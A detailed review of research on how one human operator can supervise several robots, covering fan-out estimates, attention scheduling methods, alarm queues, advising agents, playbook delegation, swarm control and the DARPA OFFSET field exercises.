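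Each person worked with two, four, six and eight robots, then repeated two of those team sizes. The number of objects collected rose as teams grew to six robots, then levelled off. Teams of six or eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, but this understates the extra work, because larger teams fetched objects from deeper in the maze. Robot losses increased between team sizes of four and six. Crandall and Cummings therefore put the observed fan-out between four and six, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object.

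Neglect time rose sharply with team size, even though the robots were the same. Crandall and Cummings measured it from the end of one interaction until the robot reached its goal or the operator intervened again. Operators with few robots had time to micromanage them and rerouted any that seemed to behave oddly, while those with more robots usually let them finish. Robots in larger teams also had further to go, which lengthened neglect time.

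Interaction time hardly changed with team size, and was about 2.3 seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. This is some evidence against Olsen and Wood's expectation that interaction time grows with team size, although Crandall and Cummings treat the time spent choosing a robot separately. They estimate that people with larger teams were less likely to choose the robot that most needed attention.

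### Four methods, no reliable answer

Crandall and Cummings then used four existing methods to predict fan-out from the data for each team size. A good method would predict a fan-out between four and six, whichever team size the data came from.

| Method | Predicted fan-out |
|---|---|
| Average number of active robots | Rises with the size of the team measured; about 4 from the eight-robot data |
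| NT/IT + 1 | Also rises; between 4 and 6 only from the six- and eight-robot data |
| NT/(IT + WT) + 1 | Fairly steady, but too low |
| Performance curves of Crandall and colleagues | 3 from the two-, four- and eight-robot data; 5 from the six-robot data |

Counting active robots measures fan-out only if the operator has more robots than they can keep active, because the count can't exceed the number available. The basic formula fails because neglect time changes with team size. Adding wait time gives steadier estimates, since larger teams have longer waits as well as longer neglect times. These estimates may be too low partly because the formula counts queueing twice. The performance curves leave out how people divide their attention, and Crandall and Cummings think the curves' reliance on averages makes predicted performance peak too early.

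Every method underestimated fan-out when it used data from only two or four robots. This seems to conflict with Perkins and colleagues' finding that the two most common older models overestimate it. The direction of the error probably depends on how researchers measure neglect time. A robot left alone can run longer than a person would normally trust it to, while a person with few robots interrupts them often.

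The model by Perkins and colleagues, which divides neglect time, addresses this problem. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) tested the model in a new setting and again found it more accurate than two older ones. After correction for measurement error, its predictions had an upper limit, while the older models' did not. Perkins calls the limit set by the robot "potential fan-out" and the number a person achieves "actual fan-out". In this model, a more capable robot raises actual fan-out only if the operator also learns to leave it alone for longer.

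### Simulating the whole range of outcomes

Averages are especially poor at predicting lost robots. Suppose a robot takes 45 seconds to leave the maze four times out of five, and 70 seconds the fifth time. An operator who sends it towards the exit with a minute left will lose it one time in five, even though its average time of 50 seconds implies that it will always get out.

Crandall and Cummings therefore built a simulation that used the full range of recorded behaviour. It combined models of how robots behave during interaction, how they behave during neglect, how long the operator takes to choose a robot, and which robot the operator chooses. Until the mission ends, the simulated operator repeatedly chooses a robot, works with it and leaves it, while the other robots behave as neglected robots did in the recordings. Averaging 10,000 simulated missions gives the expected number of objects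 collected and robots lost.

The simulation used data from one team size to predict the general trend for the others, though it was slightly pessimistic. Its predictions were less accurate the further the team size was from the one that supplied the data, and they were least accurate when the data came from teams of two robots. The simulated operator behaved like the people in the recordings, so one modelled on people with two robots didn't adapt when it had eight.

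In 2009, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme tested whether such a simulation could predict the effect of a new design before anyone used it. Sixty-four people did a similar task in four groups of 16. One group had no extra help. Another had a vision aid that suggested two possible cities and was right about 70 to 75 per cent of the time. A third had vehicles that chose their own destinations in some situations, after giving the operator 15 seconds to object. The last group had both aids.

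The researchers built the model from recordings of the group that worked without the aids, then edited those recordings to represent the aids. For the vision aid, they replaced the times people took to find a city with times from a separate test, which averaged about five seconds shorter. For the self-directing vehicles, they cut off each idle period after 15 seconds and followed it with the recorded behaviour of a vehicle that had just received a destination.

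All but two of the predictions fell within the 95 per cent confidence intervals of the observed results. Two-vehicle teams with self-directing vehicles lost more vehicles than predicted, possibly because the operators trusted the automation too much, an effect the model doesn't represent. Four-vehicle teams with both aids collected fewer objects than predicted.

These results are encouraging, but the test wasn't very demanding, because neither aid alone produced a statistically significant improvement over no help. A model that predicted no change might also have done well. The simulation is still more useful than a single fan-out number, because a designer can use it to compare the benefits of a change with its costs. It predicted that both aids together would raise the score by 16 per cent with two vehicles and 59 per cent with eight. If the aids doubled the cost of losing a vehicle, the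 gains would be 9 and 36 per cent.

The method assumes that changing one part of the system leaves the others mostly unchanged. This was wrong when Crandall and Cummings let software choose which vehicle the operator should help next. Interactions took about 1.6 seconds longer than in the earlier data, apparently because people needed more time to understand the situation of a vehicle they hadn't chosen. The simulation overestimated how many objects would be collected until the researchers corrected the interaction times.

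### When robots depend on each other

All these models assume that each robot has its own task. If two robots push a crate together, the operator can't turn away after instructing one of them, because the other must keep pace. Wang, Wang and Lewis (2008), in *Assessing cooperation in human control of heterogeneous robots*, extend the neglect-tolerance model to such cases, including teams of unlike robots. They add a measure called **coordination demand**, the share of a robot's neglect time that the operator must spend on the robots working with it:

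coordination demand = time spent coordinating its partners / NT

If a robot has a neglect time of 40 seconds and its partner needs the operator's attention for 10 of them, coordination demand is 0.25 and the operator has 30 seconds left for anything else. At a coordination demand of 1, the operator has no free time.

In one experiment, 14 people used two simulated robots to push a box down a corridor. When they drove the robots by hand, coordination demand was 1, and nobody managed any of a secondary matching task. Demand was lower when people could set waypoints for the robots, but two different robots needed more coordination than two of the same kind.

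A search experiment with 19 people showed that lower coordination demand isn't always better. Three robots mapped a building with laser scanners, and three others looked for victims with cameras. Operators could mark victims only in areas that had already been mapped. When the mapping robots had longer-range scanners, their coordination demand was higher, yet people explored more and found more victims. Low demand could also mean that the operator had forgotten some of the robots. Coordination demand therefore helps show where the operator's time goes, but ranking designs also requires a measure of results.

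### Attention that a robot doesn't need

Operators also lose time to false alarms. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) redefines fan-out to include the demands of mistaken interactions, which the usual model ignores. *Towards quantifying false alarms for effective human robot interactions* (Elara, 2011) names two measures, false alarm time and false alarm demand, and extends the model to teams of independent or cooperating robots.

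Suppose each robot needs 10 seconds of attention in every 50-second cycle, so one person can supervise five. If the operator also spends 5 seconds per cycle needlessly checking each robot while it is running, each robot takes up 15 seconds and one person can supervise only three. A clearer display might recover the lost capacity without improving the robots.

In experiments with real and simulated humanoid soccer robots, Elara and colleagues found that including false alarms significantly lowered predicted fan-out in every case. The drop shows that false alarms took up a good deal of attention. As with wait time, though, the lower estimate isn't necessarily more accurate.

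### Predicting trouble during the mission

Fan-out and the simulations help designers plan a team in advance, but they don't show when a particular operator is about to miss something. The model by Breslow and colleagues predicts this from moment to moment, using the changing time pressure of the task and where the operator is looking. In their experiments, drones were damaged when they crossed hazard areas, and the model predicted when the operator would fail to prevent it. Alerts at those moments halved the damage rate. The comparison group received no alerts, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the model's timing.

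The robot itself could also warn the operator. In *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, Norton, Admoni and colleagues describe a cycle in which a robot estimates how well it can do a task, communicates this to a person, and responds to the person's reaction. For example, a robot that fetches parts for a gearbox might report that it will probably drop the bin. If the person asks why, it can give more detail.

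Several of their metrics bear directly on fan-out. Forecasting time is how long before a failure the robot predicts it. If a toy robot predicts that it will get stuck in 15 seconds, an operator who is free within that time can redirect it before it stops. Comparing predicted with actual completion times shows whether the operator can rely on the robot's estimate of when it will next need a command. An accuracy-versus-rejection curve shows how much a robot's accuracy on the tasks it accepts improves as it rejects more tasks. Each rejection may give the operator more to do, so the robot that rejects the most tasks isn't necessarily the easiest to supervise.

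A warning helps only if the operator responds in time. Steinfeld and colleagues divide the response to a robot's request into four intervals: delivering the request, noticing it, understanding the situation and making a plan, and carrying out the plan. Measuring them separately shows whether a robot is waiting because of a slow connection, an alert that is easy to miss, or a problem that is hard to solve. Norton and colleagues call their metrics a starting point, since researchers have not yet tested some of them thoroughly.

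## How should an operator choose which robot to attend to next?

When several robots need help at once, the operator has to decide which one to help first. Olsen and Goodrich compare three ways of choosing.

With fixed rotation, the operator spends no effort choosing a robot, but a robot in trouble has to wait its turn. A security guard using fixed rotation can miss an intruder this way. With free choice, the operator looks at a summary of all the robots and picks one. The operator chooses better this way, but takes longer to choose as the team grows.

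In the third arrangement, software calculates which robot most needs attention and takes the operator to it. Selection again takes the operator almost no effort, but the result depends on how the software measures need. If it ranks robots by lack of progress, the robot with the broken wheel will always come first, even though the operator may do best to abandon it. If it shows a guard the camera pictures with the most movement, it will keep selecting trees on a windy night. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a bad measure can be worse than rotation, which at least reaches every robot. For broken robots, *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control* (Lewis, Chien and colleagues, 2014) describes a display with a button for declaring a robot dead, which stops its requests for help.

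### What people do when they choose for themselves

In the busy sessions of Cummings and Mitchell's four-drone experiment, some operators became overwhelmed. Some of these operators ignored one or more drones and concentrated on the rest, while others tried to supervise all four and missed most of their deadlines.

Flight records from two operators show the contrast. One worked with only two drones at a time, missed three targets and let a drone stray slightly into a hazardous area. The other left a drone circling at a target for nearly five minutes, missed six targets and sent a drone through a threat area. The second operator sent two drones home only after the mission was badly compromised.

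Cummings and Mitchell conclude that overloaded operators do better if they temporarily concentrate on fewer vehicles. The evidence is weak because only 12 people took part and they chose their own strategies, so the more capable operators may simply have been quicker to stop attending to a drone. Still, the zone defence in the three-robot maze experiment also worked by leaving some robots alone.

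Operators don't always choose well. *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2011 study by Crandall and colleagues, along with much older work, as evidence that people often overestimate their own capacity and fail to find the best schedule. The 2011 study also found that directing an operator to the wrong robot makes the whole system perform worse.

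A psychological model by Wickens and others suggests why people with too much to do choose tasks badly. In this model, people are drawn to tasks that are interesting, easy or noticeable, as well as to those with high priority, and they tend to stay with the task they are already doing. An operator may therefore keep steering one robot through a narrow gap while a more urgent request waits. Staying with a task is sometimes the right choice, though, because people are slower and make more errors when they alternate between tasks than when they repeat one.

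### Three rules for one queue

An invented example shows how much the order can matter. Three robots stop, first A, then B, then C, and each loses value every minute until the operator gets it moving again.

| Robot | Operator time needed | Loss per minute while stopped | Loss per minute ÷ operator time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 min | 1 | 0.17 |
| B | 3 min | 6 | 2.0 |
| C | 2 min | 1 | 0.5 |

If the operator helps them in order of arrival, A is moving after 6 minutes, B after 9 and C after 11. The total loss is 6 × 1 + 9 × 6 + 11 × 1 = 71. Two other rules do better:

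| Rule | Order | Total time stopped | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | A, B, C | 26 min | 71 |
| Shortest job first | C, B, A | 18 min | 43 |
| Highest value per minute of operator time | B, C, A | 19 min | 34 |

Taking the shortest job first gives the least total stopped time, because fewer robots have to wait through the long job. But it treats all robots as equally valuable. Helping C before B makes B wait 2 minutes and adds 12 to the loss, while helping B before C makes C wait 3 minutes and adds only 3. The difference of 9 is the gap between the last two rows. The same comparison works for any two neighbours in the queue, so the loss is smallest when the operator helps robots in the order given by the last column of the first table. Schedulers call this Smith's rule, after a 1956 paper.

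The rule assumes that the operator knows how long each job will take, that losses grow steadily, and that no new requests arrive. The operator may have to attend to a low-value robot first if it is about to miss a deadline.

Sometimes a planner can prevent the queue from forming. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, consider self-driving vehicles that need a remote driver at every traffic circle. If the vehicles follow the same route, the planner can space them so that no two are ever in traffic circles at once. Placing each new vehicle as close as possible to those already on the road doesn't always give the shortest convoy. With different routes, finding the best spacing is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of vehicles grows. A computer can still check every possibility for about five vehicles. The plan fails if other traffic changes the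 vehicles' speeds, and it is unnecessary if they can pull over and wait.

In *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams*, Cai, Dahiya and colleagues (2022) also plan in advance when the operator will take over each robot. Their algorithm keeps improving a schedule as long as time allows, and it handles much larger problems than their exact method. It requires knowing how long each job takes with and without help.

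### Helping a robot before it stops

A queue contains only robots that have already asked for help, but it may be better to help one that is still moving. Suppose a delivery robot is about to cross a pothole. Without help, it has a 50 per cent chance of getting stuck and losing 20 points, but the operator could drive it across safely in one minute. Another robot is already stuck and loses 4 points a minute. Helping the stuck robot first leaves an expected loss of 10 points at the pothole, while helping the delivery robot first loses only 4 points as the stuck robot waits.

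*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of which robot to attend to next as a **restless bandit** problem. In the basic bandit problem, named after an old term for a slot machine, a gambler decides which of several machines to play. In the restless version, the machines keep changing even while nobody plays them, as neglected robots do.

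In one model, each robot works through a series of tasks and is either running normally or stuck. A robot with seven tasks has 15 possible states: normal or stuck at each task, or finished. Nine such robots have 15⁹ combined states, about 38 billion, so a computer can't realistically work out the best decision for each state.

The mathematician Peter Whittle's approach evaluates each robot separately, using an imaginary fee for each period of the operator's help. A robot's **Whittle index** is the highest fee at which help is still worth buying in its current state. The operator helps the robot with the highest index. Nine robots with 15 states each have 38 billion joint states, but this approach needs only 9 × 15 = 135 indices.

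The method works only if help that isn't worthwhile at one fee never becomes worthwhile at a higher one. Dahiya and colleagues derived conditions that guarantee this property. They also generated 1,000 random problems for each of three weightings of future costs, and between 940 and 999 problems in each set had the property.

In simulations with up to four robots, which were small enough to compute the optimum, the index rule came within 13 per cent of it. In larger simulations, the index rule beat all the alternatives, including rules that looked one or two steps ahead. The worst rule was to help only stuck robots, chosen at random. With nine robots and three operators, the index rule took about two millionths of a second to decide, while the two-step rule took about a minute.

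These results depend on knowing each robot's chances of success with and without help. The simulated operator also doesn't have to work out what a robot is doing after switching to it, a step Olsen and Goodrich consider the main limit on fan-out.

Ranking robots one at a time also has a more basic problem. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several software agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, which it can look for in old records or request from the person. Agent A's task is urgent, and a search has a 75 per cent chance of finding its answer. Agent B's task is less urgent, but a search has only a 10 per cent chance of finding its answer. With only these two agents, answering A first is slightly better, with an expected cost of 6.10 compared with 6.14 for answering B first.

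If we add C, whose task is the least urgent and whose answer isn't in the records, answering B first becomes better, with a loss of 7.36 compared with 7.65 for answering A first. This is because A will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. Nothing about A or B has changed, so no score calculated from each task separately can give the right order in both cases.

Wang and colleagues used simulations to compare a policy that ignores competition for the operator with one that calculates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. The difference was small for small groups. With three or four tasks, the first policy averaged 1.24 per cent above the lowest possible cost and the second 0.07 per cent. With 48 tasks, the second policy's cost was 12.1 per cent lower than the first's. A simple ranking may therefore be good enough for a few robots, especially if they can't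 free themselves once stuck, as in Dahiya and colleagues' model.

### Learning from the operator's own choices

Software can learn to predict which robot the operator would choose to help, rather than calculating which one to help. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) record a person's choices among robots few enough to watch at once, then apply the same preferences to a larger team.

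They assume that the person gives each robot a score according to its situation and usually picks one with a high score:

probability of choosing robot i = e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score) over all robots

If three robots have scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, the person would choose them about 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. A neural network learns the scores that best explain the recorded choices.

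The formula compares robots with each other, which matters because an operator who helps one robot may have wanted to help another as well. A simpler method treats every robot the operator didn't choose as not needing help. Swamy and colleagues trained both methods on a simulated operator with four robots and tested them with twelve. Their method picked the simulated operator's top-ranked robot 79 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the simpler method.

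Twelve people then guided twelve robots through a video-game course with hazards and health packs. In some trials they chose robots themselves, and in others the software regularly switched them to the robot it predicted they would choose. The teams did significantly better with the software. On a seven-point scale, people rated the ease of guiding the robots 4.5 with the software and 2.9 without it. They also felt more successful with it, but that difference almost disappeared once they saw their scores.

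This method can be used without knowing the robots' chances of failure, but it copies the person's mistakes. Operators who keep robots moving even when this makes the search worse, as in the Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon experiments, would train the software to do the same. People may also change their priorities when they supervise more robots, and choices recorded with four robots wouldn't show that.

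### Open and forced queues

Lewis and colleagues tested what they call the attention scheduling hypothesis, that people work as well when software chooses the robot as when they choose it themselves. People searched a simulated office building for victims while robots followed preset routes and sometimes broke down. With an "open" queue, the operator saw every robot's status and chose which one to fix. With a "forced" queue, the operator saw one request at a time and had to deal with it before seeing the next.

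In the first experiment, 30 people supervised six robots in three 15-minute sessions, one without alarms, one with an open queue and one with a forced first-come queue. All breakdowns were equally hard to fix, so the two queues should have worked equally well. The number of victims found and the area covered didn't differ significantly between sessions. But with the open queue, people were quicker to select a robot that had a victim in view. Their delays added up to 1,303 seconds, compared with 1,548 for the forced queue and 1,559 without alarms.

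The second experiment gave another 30 people eight robots with breakdowns of varying difficulty. It included a forced queue that showed the shortest job first, which in theory should get the most repairs done.

| Average per session | Open queue | Forced, shortest job first | Forced, first come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns fixed | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Distance the robots travelled | 321 m | 310 m | 293 m |
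| Victims seen on camera but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False or duplicate victim marks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Again, neither the number of victims found nor the distance travelled differed significantly. People missed the most victims with the open queue. Lewis and colleagues suggest that choosing robots took attention away from the search. Another possible reason is that with more robots working, more victims come into view, so there are more chances to miss one.

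*Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) presents the second experiment as evidence that software can schedule attention effectively, because the shortest-job queue did not differ significantly from the best result on any measure except missed victims. Two years later, Lewis and colleagues concluded that the two experiments together don't confirm the hypothesis. The later reading is more convincing, since in theory the shortest-job queue should have done better than free choice unless people already followed that rule themselves. The comparison between the two forced queues does suggest that a good order is better than a poor one.

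The 2018 experiment by Chien and colleagues tested unreliable alarms. Forty-eight people each used one type of queue, which detected either 90 or 50 per cent of breakdowns. Reliability hardly affected results with the shortest-job queue. With the open queue, people fixed more breakdowns when the alarms were reliable, but they reported a heavier workload than people with an equally reliable forced queue.

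The forced queue's stability may not be much of an advantage. People could also select a robot by clicking on its camera picture, and those with the shortest-job queue mostly did that, so a failure of that queue couldn't hurt them much.

### Does directed attention cost situation awareness?

The main objection to letting software choose is that operators lose track of the team and need longer to understand each robot's situation, as Crandall and Cummings found. In the second queue experiment, people with the first-come queue took about 50 per cent longer than those with the open queue to mark a victim after selecting the robot that had seen it. Lewis and colleagues treat this interval as a measure of situation awareness, but the results for it are inconsistent. In the first experiment, according to their text, marking took longest with the open queue, at 17.6 seconds compared with 14.9 without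 alarms, but their summary table gives the opposite order.

The distance between successive robots doesn't explain why people work less well with a forced queue. One explanation was that forced queues send people back and forth across the building, while people left to themselves choose a nearby robot with familiar surroundings. *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* (Lewis, Chien and colleagues, 2014) checked this by measuring the distance between each robot selected and the one before it. In the first experiment, the average was 22.7 with the forced queue and 23.1 with the open one, and the second experiment showed no significant difference either. The cause remains unknown, but people may work less well because they didn't choose to switch or because the queue conflicts with what they were planning to do.

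The strongest evidence against the objection is Swamy and colleagues' finding that participants did better when the software switched them automatically. Their results may differ from those with the search robots because people had less to work out after a switch. The game robots all ran the same short course, so a glance was probably enough to understand a robot's situation. The search robots were in different rooms, and the operator had to find each one on a map and work out which way it was facing. Automatic switching is therefore most promising where a robot's situation is easy to understand, or where the display makes it clear.

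### Advice the operator can refuse

Software can also recommend an action and leave the decision to the operator. In *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration*, Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues (2015) built an advising agent for search and rescue that looks only a short way ahead when it compares possible actions. In a test with 44 non-experts, both the team's performance and the operators' satisfaction improved significantly. *Human-multi-robot team collaboration using advising agents* reports a significant improvement with more than 100 operators, in search and rescue and in warehouse work, using both simulated and physical robots.

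These studies support giving operators advice, but they don't show that advice works better than automatic switching. Swamy and colleagues tried a version of their system that only highlighted the recommended robot. It tended to confuse people, who preferred the automatic switch. A recommendation adds one more thing to consider unless the operator can quickly see the reason for it. The "active" aid for the four drones did even worse, because its warnings drew attention away from more urgent problems.

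In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) develop an agent that advises people supervising several drones. *HECTOR* (2026), a paper on supervising robot fleets, still describes deciding when and how operators should check and intervene as a central bottleneck. It also notes that no universal measure reliably predicts whether a robot's plan will keep working once the robot starts it.

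## What is gained by commanding a team of robots as one unit?

Better scheduling shortens the queue, but each robot still takes up some of the operator's time. Commanding the whole team at once avoids much of this work. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, classify tasks by their **command complexity**, which is how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. They use notation from computer science, in which O(n), read "order n", means that the effort grows in proportion to the number of robots, n.

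The toy robots, with their 40 seconds of running and 10 seconds of attention, show how much this matters.

| Command complexity | Typical task | Operator time per 50-second cycle | Largest team |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(1), constant | Marking an area on a map for the whole team to search | 10 s for any number of robots | No limit from commands |
| O(n), proportional | Giving each robot its own waypoints | 10 s per robot | 5 |
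| O(>n), faster than proportional | Steering several robots by hand as they push a box | 10 s per robot, plus 2 s for each pair | 3 |

Suppose the operator spends 2 seconds coordinating each pair of robots, which is an invented figure. Four robots form six pairs, so coordination adds 12 seconds, and the robots would need 52 seconds of attention every 50 seconds.

The fan-out formula, NT/IT + 1, describes O(n) tasks. If one command serves a whole team, the formula still gives five for these timings, but the result is now the number of teams. One person could command five teams of ten robots, provided that the robots in each team avoid collisions and divide the work without help. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) likewise points out that fan-out applies again once an operator splits a large group into smaller ones. If the smaller groups get in each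 other's way, the operator's effort grows faster than the number of groups.

A single mission usually mixes these kinds of work. An operator can send fifty robots to search an area with one command, but still has to confirm each victim or approve each target separately. Watching the robots may also get harder as the group grows. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that larger groups feel more demanding even when people only monitor them. But the 2018 survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* describes experiments in which neither the number of instructions nor the operator's workload changed significantly with group size.

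### Calling a play

A delegation interface lets the operator choose how much detail to give when handing over a task. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, base theirs on a sports team's playbook. The players already know what each named play involves, so the captain only has to call it and perhaps change a detail.

In the toy world, a play called "search the wood" might divide the wood into strips, assign a robot to each strip and plan the routes. The operator could leave all of this to the software, or choose the robots, or draw one route by hand and let the software plan the rest. This requires the operator and the software to share a model of how the task breaks down into smaller tasks. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, proposed such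 an interface mainly for combat drones, but thought that much of their approach would suit any unmanned vehicle. With such an interface, the level of automation can differ from one task to the next, and the operator decides when to change it (Perceptronics Solutions, 2007).

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested a simple playbook in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Each person supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. In the first of three experiments, the opponents unpredictably attacked or defended, and people with the delegation interface won more often and finished sooner. In the second, people did best when they could both call plays and send robots to waypoints by hand, although they reported a slightly higher workload.

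The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract the instructions could be and in whether a play could go to one robot or several. The flexible interfaces were better with four robots but not with eight, possibly because choosing how to give a command also takes attention, and people with eight robots had little to spare. The experiments support giving operators of small teams a choice of commands, but they are weak evidence that plays raise fan-out.

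Designers also can't foresee every situation, so an operator who can only call plays has no good response when none of them fits. Manual control is one solution, which may be why combining it with plays worked best in the second experiment. But the operator must then go back to instructing robots one at a time, just when the situation is unusual.

### Robots that share out the search

Robots can also coordinate with each other without a command from the operator. In *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue*, Wang, Lewis and Scerri had 14 people use three simulated robots to look for victims in a damaged building. Each person searched for 20 minutes with cooperating robots and for 20 minutes with robots that stopped after every command. In the cooperative mode, each robot's software identified places that still needed exploring and exchanged plans with the other robots, so that no two covered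 the same ground. The operator could still take over any robot.

People explored more of the building with the cooperating robots (p = 0.002) and found more victims (p = 0.044). Both tests were one-tailed, meaning they looked for a difference in only one direction. The finding about victims is fragile, because a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.09, which is not significant.

People also switched between robots more often in the cooperative mode, and those who switched more found more victims. People who gave a moderate number of movement commands found more victims than those who gave very few or very many. Six of the 14 participants trusted the automation enough to change its plans only when they had time to spare. They found more victims than the others, but they also said they were better at using the interface, so trust may not have been the cause.

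Wang and colleagues don't credit the improvement to cooperation alone, because only the cooperating robots could plan their own paths. A fairer test would include robots that plan their own paths but don't cooperate. The experiment used only three robots, so it also can't show whether cooperation lets one person supervise a larger team.

### Steering a swarm

Software that assigns roles to robots, as Playbook and the search robots' software do, has trouble with very large teams. According to Sycara and Lewis, the robots have to exchange so many messages that coordination becomes too slow. A swarm avoids this because each robot reacts only to its own surroundings and its neighbours. Under a simple flocking rule, for instance, each robot keeps its distance from nearby robots, matches their speed and direction, and stays near their centre. No robot has a plan for the whole flock. A swarm is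 therefore easy to enlarge, but it is hard to instruct because designers build in its behaviour beforehand.

Kolling and colleagues describe four ways for an operator to influence a swarm. The operator can select a behaviour from a library, such as spreading out or gathering at one point. The operator can also change a parameter of the rules, such as the distance between robots, which has a less direct effect and which few researchers have tested with people. A third way is to alter the surroundings, usually virtually, by placing a beacon that affects any robot near it. The fourth is to steer a few leaders that the other robots react to. In one small study, people steered a single robot that pushed its neighbours in chosen directions, and their swarms were significantly better at finding radiation sources than a fully autonomous swarm.

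Leaders work best when the other robots can recognise them and copy their heading. But if the robots' sensors are very inaccurate, leaders can work better by looking like any other robot and shifting the average heading of the robots around them.

Sycara and Lewis report an experiment in which 32 novices guided a simulated swarm to collect information that appeared at random places, in five environments ranging from open ground to rooms and corridors. The novices did better when they selected a group of robots and gave it a behaviour than when they placed beacons. A program written for the task beat the human operators on open ground, but operators using selection beat the program in the more complex environments. An operator can therefore improve a swarm's performance even with a small set of general-purpose behaviours, mainly where a fixed program is poorly suited to the surroundings.

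### When the operator should wait

A swarm may perform better if the operator waits before giving the next command, an effect called **neglect benevolence**. The neglect-time model assumes the opposite, that a robot's performance declines after the operator leaves. When a flock is commanded to turn, some robots turn before others, and the flock needs time to close up again. If the operator orders another turn too soon, the flock may break into pieces.

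In a target-searching experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe, operators who gave frequent commands did worse than those who let the swarm settle. This doesn't prove that the commands caused the worse results, since an operator whose search is going badly may also intervene more. But researchers have proved mathematically that waiting can be better than acting at once for swarms whose motion follows linear equations, and they have found a way to calculate the best moment to act. People can learn to approximate that moment with practice, and a display that takes the swarm's rules into account seems to help.

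Communication delays make the timing harder because the operator sees the swarm's earlier position. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, by Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, studies the two problems together. Kolling and colleagues report that longer delays worsened performance, but that a simple display predicting the swarm's movements reduced the harm.

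Because of neglect benevolence, the next command to a group can come too early as well as too late. Suppose a flock needs 15 seconds to settle after a turn and then holds its course well for another 25. The operator should return between 15 and 40 seconds after the command, and can spend the first 15 seconds on another group. An operator who stays to make corrections loses that time and may also split the flock, which leaves two groups to command.

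### A hundred vehicles and one commander

The largest field test of team commands was OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. It aimed to launch 250 air and ground vehicles from a small area, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023). Teams took part in six field exercises at mock towns that the US Army uses for training.

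Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one of these teams in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* At the third exercise, the team used up to 55 drones and 30 ground vehicles. By the sixth, in November 2021, it had up to 139 drones and 44 ground vehicles, along with virtual vehicles that looked almost the same as the real ones to the person in command.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan of "tactics", such as surveying a building, and the commander released it in phases. Software then chose nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, and the vehicles planned their own routes. During the mission, the commander could also create new tactics and assign them to specific vehicles or a group, or let the software choose the vehicles. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander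 is like a quarterback, who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. An algorithm used these readings to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale up to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, about 3 per cent of the estimates (377 of 12,181) showed overload.

Overload was more common when the team was under pressure. On 16 November, visitors came to watch, and the commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. During the first 35 minutes, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload, compared with 5 per cent for the rest of the shift. Many vehicles blocked each other as they left the launch area, and the commander stepped in sooner than usual to free them.

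The number of vehicles explains little of the difference in workload between shifts. The highest average workload came in an indoor session with only 26 virtual vehicles. The longest period of overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, occurred while the team was struggling with communication and software faults and trying to start 30 virtual vehicles. The missions differed too much to compare reliably, but this is roughly what one would expect if most commands took the same effort for a large group as for a small one.

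Both commanders said that picking vehicles individually added to their workload, and one said it left no attention for higher-level tasks. In one shift with both real and virtual vehicles, the software would assign either kind to a tactic. Launching a real drone could have endangered staff in the launch area, so the commander had to search for virtual ones by hand. The work needed for a command then grew with the number of vehicles instead of staying constant, and the commander described feeling "red lined".

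Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", which is too strong if it means a hundred real robots at the same time. On 16 November, the commander used 103 different vehicles over the whole shift, some of them virtual. During the visitors' 35 minutes, the commander used 74 real vehicles, many of which flew more than once. On another day, one commander had more than a hundred vehicles on tasks at once, but all of them were virtual.

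The workload figures are also rough. The researchers had trained the algorithm on a different job, supervising a single simulated aircraft. They couldn't track the commanders' eyes inside the headset, so they used a model's average for visual workload. The study had only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system since 2017, so it doesn't show what a newly trained operator could do.

The commander also had help from people who changed batteries, watched for safety problems and looked after the communication software. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of another OFFSET swarm, lists five human roles, including a commander who set the objectives, a separate swarm operator and a "swarm health engineer". One person may be able to direct a very large group, but these exercises don't show that one person is enough to keep it running.

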